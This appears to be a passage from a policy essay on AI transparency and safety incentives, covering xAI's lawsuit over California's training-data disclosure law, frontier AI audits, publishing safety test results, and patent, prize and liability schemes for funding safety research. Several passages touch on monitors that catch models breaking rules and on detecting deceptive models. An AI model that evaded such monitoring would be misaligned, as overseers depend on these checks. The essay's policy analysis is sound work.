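xAI sued on 29 December 2025. In its motion to block the law, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it called AB 2013 a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap. The company argues that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague to follow.

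Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. PPC Land reports that he found xAI's property claim too abstract, since the company had to show that the law would make it reveal actual trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticising the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but an injunction requires more than that.

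Goodwin (2026) points out that nobody has explained how much detail a "high-level" summary needs. This helps xAI argue that the law is vague, but it weakens the trade secret claim, because a company that can comply with a few general sentences need not reveal any secrets. LawAI, a research institute, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, which is of little use to competitors or safety researchers.

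xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. This is plausible if a company has found an unusual source that nobody else has thought of, and much less so for the public internet. California's lawyers answer that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Supporters of the law also stress what the public gains. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control access to information about how their systems work, and that people need some of it to make informed choices as consumers and citizens.

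The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so Bernal's ruling is the latest and developers still have to post their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law for now, so the constitutional questions would remain open whichever side wins.

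### What an outside auditor needs to see

xAI's objection is to telling the public. Musk has accepted outside scrutiny of another kind by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains that companies should monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

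The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The six companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their technical controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

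The value of an audit depends on what the auditor is allowed to access. Suppose a company states that it removed dangerous biology from its training data and that its monitor catches 95 percent of a model's attempts to break the rules. An auditor who can use only the public version of the model can't check either claim, because the first requires access to the data or to records of the filtering, and the second requires running the monitor on new cases and reading the model's hidden reasoning.

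Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend giving auditors access to staff, models' internal workings, training processes, and records of how the company uses its computers. They propose four levels of assurance, the first of which corresponds to the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company says. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but in January 2026 nobody yet had the technical means to reach the top two levels.

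Developers can reasonably worry that an auditor who sees everything will leak something or later work for a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on company premises, under strict confidentiality agreements, or having an AI system analyse it and report only the conclusions. They also want waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry. The company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted one. Financial auditors already see confidential accounts on similar terms, so trade secrets are a weak reason to refuse an audit altogether.

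Choosing the auditor is a harder problem. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the objection is sound. A company could hire the consultants who designed its controls, ask them to examine only the parts that work and truthfully announce that it had passed. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want a body that can withdraw bad auditors' accreditation.

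Government secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. The administration reviews advanced models under a voluntary framework that it had kept confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president on 9 September to publish it. Outsiders cannot judge whether a model passed a meaningful review if they know neither the evidence nor the standard.

### Secret methods, public test results

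A rule could treat how a developer builds a model differently from what the model turns out to do. Developers could keep their capability methods secret, including the model's design, the training procedure and the mix of data, and any official or auditor who leaked them would face penalties. But developers who used more than a certain amount of computing would have to run specified safety tests, publish the results and report serious incidents to a regulator, which would warn other companies with similar models. Developers could not use a result's commercial value as a reason to withhold it.

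Since 1978, American pesticide law has similarly let the public see the results of safety tests on a registered pesticide, but generally not how the company manufactures it. Monsanto argued that disclosing its data amounted to taking its property. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that such data could be property, but held that a company has no claim if it submits data knowing the government may disclose it. The government might owe compensation only for data it had earlier promised to keep confidential.

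A duty to publish safety tests on future models would therefore have a fair chance of surviving a property claim, though developers could still challenge it as compelled speech. A duty to publish the training recipe would be less likely to survive. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette companies to hand over the ingredients of each brand for possible publication.

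The rule would influence AI development mainly through disclosure, because trade secret law already protects the methods. Suppose rivals need two years to rediscover either a company's new training method or a fault in the resulting models. If the company has to reveal the fault, rivals can start looking for it immediately, but they still need two years to rediscover the method. Safety knowledge then spreads faster than capability knowledge, as differential technological development requires. Much stronger protection for the methods could undo some of this effect by making capability research more profitable.

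Developers could object that publishing results would help attackers, especially if the results explain how to make a safeguard fail. Security researchers deal with this by telling the manufacturer about a flaw first and giving it time for a repair, often 90 days, before publishing. AI developers could likewise wait to publish until they have had time to fix a flaw, and give only the regulator the details that would stay dangerous even after a repair. The reason for secrecy would then be danger to the public, which a regulator can check, rather than value to the company.

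Another objection is that test results reveal commercial information, since a high score on a hacking test shows rivals what is possible. But companies already advertise their models' flattering scores, and publishing a score with the test conditions would not show rivals how to reach it.

A disclosure rule could also discourage testing. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a one in ten chance of finding a serious fault, and finding it early would save the company $30 million. The test is worth $3 million on average, so the company runs it. If publishing the fault would cost $25 million in lost sales, the test is worth only $500,000, which is less than it costs, so the company skips it. The rule therefore has to require certain tests as well as publication, and outside auditors should be able to choose some of them. For tests beyond the required ones, the regulator could let a company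 report a fault confidentially and publish it only after the repair. Companies would then have less reason to avoid testing, and other developers could still get the warning.

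## Could an exclusivity reward for AI safety inventions work?

A disclosure rule would spread what developers already know about safety, but it would not reward anyone for learning more. The Orphan Drug Act suggests a way to add that reward: give inventors of safety technology stronger protection from competition than other inventors get.

### What the law would offer

An inventor would apply for a safety designation, much as drug companies apply for orphan status, by showing that the invention's main effect is to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Patent examiners would decide on the patent application within months. The patent owner would get either several extra years of protection or an extension it could sell to the owner of another product. In return, it would have to license the invention to any AI developer at a royalty set by an official, so that no company could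 keep a good safeguard from its rivals.

Congress could not simply copy the drug law's exclusivity, because no American statute makes AI developers get approval before they release a model. Even if one did, a regulator applying the same rule would have to reject a model for containing a competitor's safeguard. The reward therefore has to be a patent. The compulsory licence has a precedent in the US Clean Air Act, which lets a court order a patent owner to license the invention to companies that need it to meet emission limits and have no reasonable alternative.

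Lawmakers and campaigners have proposed parts of this package. The *Leadership in Critical and Emerging Technologies Act* (2025), a bill from U.S. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch, would create a faster queue for up to 15,000 patent applications. The queue would cover inventions that improve AI "safety, trust, security, or responsible use", but also foundation models, reinforcement learning, chip design and quantum computing. Safety applications would move ahead of those in unrelated fields, such as furniture, but not ahead of those for more capable AI, so the bill would not change the order in which AI technologies arrive. In June 2026 U.S. Representative Lance Gooden offered a similar pilot in the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

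Another proposal resembles the orphan drug tax credit. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that commercial pressure leads companies to prioritize fast deployment over safety and security research. Unlike a patent, a tax incentive would help a developer that uses its safety work only in its own models.

### Telling safety from capability

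Even though the drug law relies on a count of patients, companies relabelled parts of common diseases as rare ones. AI safety has no equivalent count. The closest thing is a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Then they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. In the table, 100 percent means identical rankings, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

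| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
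| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

Capability benchmarks agreed with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table are hard to distinguish from tests of capability. A developer could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They also found it difficult to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability, which is a problem for an examiner who has only a written description of an invention. The figures may have changed since 2024, because developers have trained newer models to avoid some of these faults.

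An office could use such measurements to reward only the improvement that would not have come anyway, which is also what Congress's original profitability test for orphan drugs tried to do. It would test a model with and without the invention and calculate

G = ΔS − b · ΔK

where ΔS is the change in the safety score, ΔK is the change in the capability score, and b is the number of safety points that models normally gain with each point of capability. Suppose b is 2, and an invention adds 9 points of safety and 4 of capability. Eight of the safety points would have come with the extra capability, so G is only 1. The formula also works when b is negative, as it would be for sycophancy. A method that reduces flattery only by making the model less capable gets no credit.

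Training from human feedback shows how even this test could mislead. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method partly to make AI systems follow human intentions. When OpenAI applied it to language models in 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The training also slightly lowered scores on some standard capability tests, so the method might well have passed. But OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT, whose success drew huge investment into more capable AI. The method made models better behaved, but it also made them much easier to sell, which a benchmark would not have measured.

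A monitor could have a similar effect. A company that trusts its monitor may let AI agents run for longer and with more access to its computers. This may still be safer than running the agents without a monitor, but an examiner would have to predict how customers will use the monitor, as well as look at how it performs in a test.

A list of approved technologies would be simpler to apply, but it would soon be out of date. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) points out that the EU's first proposal for an AI Act, from 2021, did not use the words "large language model", "transformer" or "generative" anywhere in its more than 100 pages. Three years later, generative AI was regulators' main concern.

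Patent examiners are also badly placed to judge safety. In focus groups with GAO, Congress's audit office, nearly 50 examiners described putting the number of applications they review ahead of quality. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026, reports that the patent office has since cut training and made examiners review more applications. The share of examiners who leave each year rose from 2.9 percent in 2020 to 7.6 percent in 2025. A technical agency with its own models and computers would do better. Similarly, the FDA, not the patent office, decides which drugs qualify for orphan status.

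Patent offices have had some success in sorting inventions by purpose when the reward was small. From 2009, several countries offered faster examination of patent applications for "green" inventions. *Fast-tracking “green” patent applications* (Dechezleprêtre, 2013) compared seven of these schemes. The American office first used its technical categories to decide what was green, but found them too restrictive and within months accepted a short statement from the applicant instead. The British office asked only for a letter explaining the environmental benefit. It rejected about 1 percent of requests, and almost all of those it accepted concerned green technology. South Korea, which required government funding or certification for many technologies, rejected 158 of 604 requests.

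British applicants had little reason to lie, because they could gain only a faster decision. An AI company would have much more reason to exaggerate if designation brought an extension that it could sell for $100 million. Such categories can also be political. Brazil's scheme excluded nuclear power, which emits very little carbon, after the Fukushima accident.

### Who would buy the invention

Exclusivity cannot create demand, but some safety technology already has customers. Companies buy tools that stop hackers from stealing their data, and they prefer AI systems that follow instructions. Bryan and Teodoridis suggest that competition to build better coding assistants may make AI easier to control as a by-product. But a special reward for inventors who serve these customers would often go to work they would have done anyway.

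The harder cases are technologies that mainly protect strangers, such as a method for detecting that a model is helping someone make a biological weapon. ARI cites OpenAI's history as a warning. In 2023 the company promised 20 percent of its computing power to a new team working on the control of very advanced AI. Less than a year later the team was gone and both its leaders had resigned. An outside inventor can't count on selling to developers if even one that had publicly promised such work did not keep its team together, though one company's reorganisation does not prove that developers undervalue safety.

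Liability would change what developers are willing to pay. Suppose a monitor reduces the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, which saves society $10 million a year on average. A developer that would have to pay for the whole accident should be willing to spend up to $10 million a year on the monitor, but one that would never have to pay has no financial reason to buy it. A developer that would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion should be willing to spend only up to $2 million a year, because other people would bear the rest of the loss.

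A legal requirement to use some effective monitor would create demand in a similar way, and an ordinary patent might then be enough of a reward. The exclusivity law would add the most where developers want a safeguard but would pay slightly too little for it. Such safeguards probably account for a small share of the safety research that needs money.

### The price of a safeguard

Society benefits most if every developer uses a good safeguard, but its owner may earn more by selling to only a few. Suppose five developers would pay at most $10 million, $6 million, $3 million, $2 million and $1 million a year for a monitor. If the owner must charge everyone the same price, it earns the most by charging $6 million, for a total of $12 million a year from two customers. The other three developers don't get the monitor, and they may be the ones with the weakest safeguards.

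A compulsory licence at $1 million would let all five use the monitor, but it would cut the owner's earnings from $12 million to $5 million, removing more than half of the reward for the invention. A royalty based on each developer's revenue would do better, provided that developers with higher revenue are also willing to pay more. The government could instead restore the full reward by paying the owner the missing $7 million, but taxpayers would then provide most of the reward, and the patent would do little except establish who should receive it.

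Even a free licence may not be enough to spread an invention. In 2008 four companies, including IBM, Nokia and Sony, set up the Eco-Patent Commons, through which companies let anyone use their environmental patents for free. By the time it closed in 2016, it offered 248 patents covering 94 inventions. Jorge Contreras, Bronwyn Hall and Christian Helmers studied the commons after it closed and found that it had not increased the spread of these inventions. They also found problems in how its members had organised it.

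The companies chose which patents to give away, so they may have kept the most useful ones. An official who imposes compulsory licences on valuable safety patents would avoid that problem. But a patent licence only gives a developer permission to use the invention. To make a monitor work, the developer may also need the inventor's code, test data and advice, and engineers with time to install it. A compulsory licence would be more useful if it included working code, but the inventor might then forgo the designation and keep the method secret.

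### The wait for a patent

Squires (2026), in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, told Congress in March 2026 that the average wait was 22.2 months for an examiner's first response and 27.9 months for a final decision. The wait had grown partly because the office was working through its oldest applications. GAO reports that by August the wait for a final decision was 11 percent longer than in January 2025, which would make it about 29 months if GAO and Squires used the same measure.

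AI changes a great deal in that time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tracks how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that AI models complete half the time. This length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about 215 times during a wait of 27.9 months. If models could do one-hour tasks when an inventor filed for a patent, they would be doing tasks of more than five working weeks by the time the patent office decided.

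That does not mean that safety methods lose their value 215 times over. Developers still train models from human feedback, nearly a decade after researchers first proposed it for modern AI systems. But a monitor built to catch the mistakes of one generation of models may miss those of the next. If the profit from a method shrinks steadily as the method ages, the share of its total value that has gone by the time of the grant is

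1 − e^(−(r + d)g)

where g is the wait in years, r is the discount rate and d is the rate at which the profit shrinks. The table assumes that profit starts at $10 million a year on the day of filing and that the discount rate is 10 percent. The faster decision takes seven months, and the last column gives the value, on the day of filing, of extending a 20-year patent by five years.

| Time for profit to halve | Value gone after 27.9 months | Value gone after 7 months | Value of five extra years |
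|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 84% | 37% | $1.60 |
| 5 years | 43% | 13% | $250,000 |

A longer patent is therefore almost worthless for a technology that changes this fast. Faster examination is worth more, although the table overstates what an inventor loses by waiting, because the inventor can sell a product before the patent is granted, and American law sometimes lets the owner claim royalties for use between the application's publication and the grant. An extension would also keep its value if the owner could sell it to a company with a long-lived product, such as a drug. But patients would then pay for AI safety through higher drug prices, as they may soon do for antibiotics in Europe. Such a valuable reward would also require the strictest definition of safety.

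Patent offices can process applications faster. Dechezleprêtre found that the green schemes shortened the time to a grant by up to 75 percent, which is the source of the seven months in the table. Later patents also cited the fast-tracked ones sooner, so other inventors may have learned from them more quickly. But applicants tended to choose their more valuable inventions for the fast track, which might explain some of those citations.

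Inventors requested the fast track for only a small share of green patent applications, ranging from less than 1 percent in Australia to about 20 percent in Britain, with 8 percent in the United States. Some applicants may not have known about the schemes, but many prefer a slow decision because it lets them put off the costs of a patent until they know whether the invention will sell. The schemes appealed most to start-ups that were raising money and had little revenue. Small AI safety companies might use a fast track for the same reason. American inventors in any field can already pay for one, so a safety scheme would mostly save them the fee.

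The study measured how quickly patents were granted and how often later patents cited them. It did not test whether the schemes increased green research. A faster decision on an existing invention is a weak reason to start a new project.

### Other ways to pay for safety

A government could reward safety research without using exclusivity, or make developers want the results. The table compares the main options.

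| Policy | What officials must judge | Who pays | Effect on adoption | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety exclusivity | Whether each invention is safety technology | Developers that use it | Limits it, unless licences are compulsory | Months or years for each patent |
| Research grants | Which projects look promising | Taxpayers or donors | Results are usually public | Funders can change topics each year |
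| Prizes | Who best met a published target | Taxpayers or donors | Rules can require free release | Organisers must set the target in advance |
| Purchase commitments | Whether a product meets a specification | Taxpayers or donors | Buyer can make the product free or cheap | Pays once the product works |
| Liability | Who caused a harm | Developers that cause harm | Gives developers a reason to use safeguards | Courts act after the harm, but fear of a lawsuit acts earlier |
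| Release licensing | Whether a model is safe enough | Developers | Can make safeguards compulsory | Acts before release |

Grants suit a fast-moving field best and don't require a paying customer. Bryan and Teodoridis think safety may be easier to encourage outside the private sector, but they warn that academics also respond to incentives, such as what journals will publish and what funders like. Grants don't solve the problem of defining safety research either, since a university can describe capability research as safety research to get one. But a funder can correct that mistake the following year.

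Prizes work when someone can measure success. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest that ended in 2025 for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The winning team received $4 million, and the rules required finalists to release their systems for anyone to use. This requirement solved the diffusion problem, although a tool that finds flaws also helps attackers. A similar contest for detecting deception in AI models would be much harder to design, because there is no agreed set of real cases to check the answers against.

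A purchase commitment is a promise to buy something that does not exist yet. In 2009 governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies were already close to finishing suitable vaccines, so the money probably did more to expand production than to start new research. In the monitor example, a government could promise $12 million a year for a monitor that passes secret tests, then let all five developers use it for free. The inventor would earn as much as it would from a monopoly, and three more developers would have the monitor. Officials would still have to describe a good monitor before anyone had built one, and update the tests as models changed.

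Under liability, no one has to decide what counts as safety technology. A developer facing a large claim can spend money on monitoring, better training or a delayed release, whichever reduces the risk most cheaply. Bryan and Teodoridis write that economic theory gives much more support to liability than to advance bans when regulators know little about a technology. They also warn that very strong liability can discourage useful experiments, because a developer pays for the harm but does not receive all the benefits of a breakthrough. Liability is weakest against the largest disasters, because a bankrupt company cannot pay its victims and a court cannot reverse the damage.

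Release licensing, which requires a developer to get official approval before offering a powerful model, is better suited to such disasters. Officials would also have to decide whether a particular model is safe enough, rather than whether a training method belongs to safety or capability. That is still a hard question, but tests of the finished model can help answer it.

Officials might approve only what they already understand. According to Bryan and Teodoridis, the US Atomic Energy Commission began in 1962 to accept only applications for "proven reactor concepts". Companies had been studying dozens of designs, but the world's nuclear industry settled on light water reactors, which even at the time did not look like the best choice for safety or efficiency. An AI regulator that insisted on a particular kind of monitor could discourage the invention of better ones. The regulator would do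 better to set a standard for results and let developers choose how to meet it.

Approval could also depend on how developers plan to use a model. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled the adoption of a technology whose harms might be irreversible and affect many industries at once. As Bryan and Teodoridis summarise the result, if a government can't set a separate tax for each industry, it may be best to keep the technology out of high-risk uses until experience in safer ones shows that the harms are unlikely. For example, a company might use an AI agent for office work for a year before putting it in a nuclear plant. In the model, faster progress can justify slower adoption if the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity. The fast progress that makes a patent arrive too late therefore strengthens the case for checking a model before release.

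If regulators did require safeguards, specialist companies would have customers, and patents could then help some of them raise money. The compulsory licence would also matter more, because without it the owner of the only monitor that met the standard could charge almost any price, or keep a competitor's models off the market by refusing to license the monitor.
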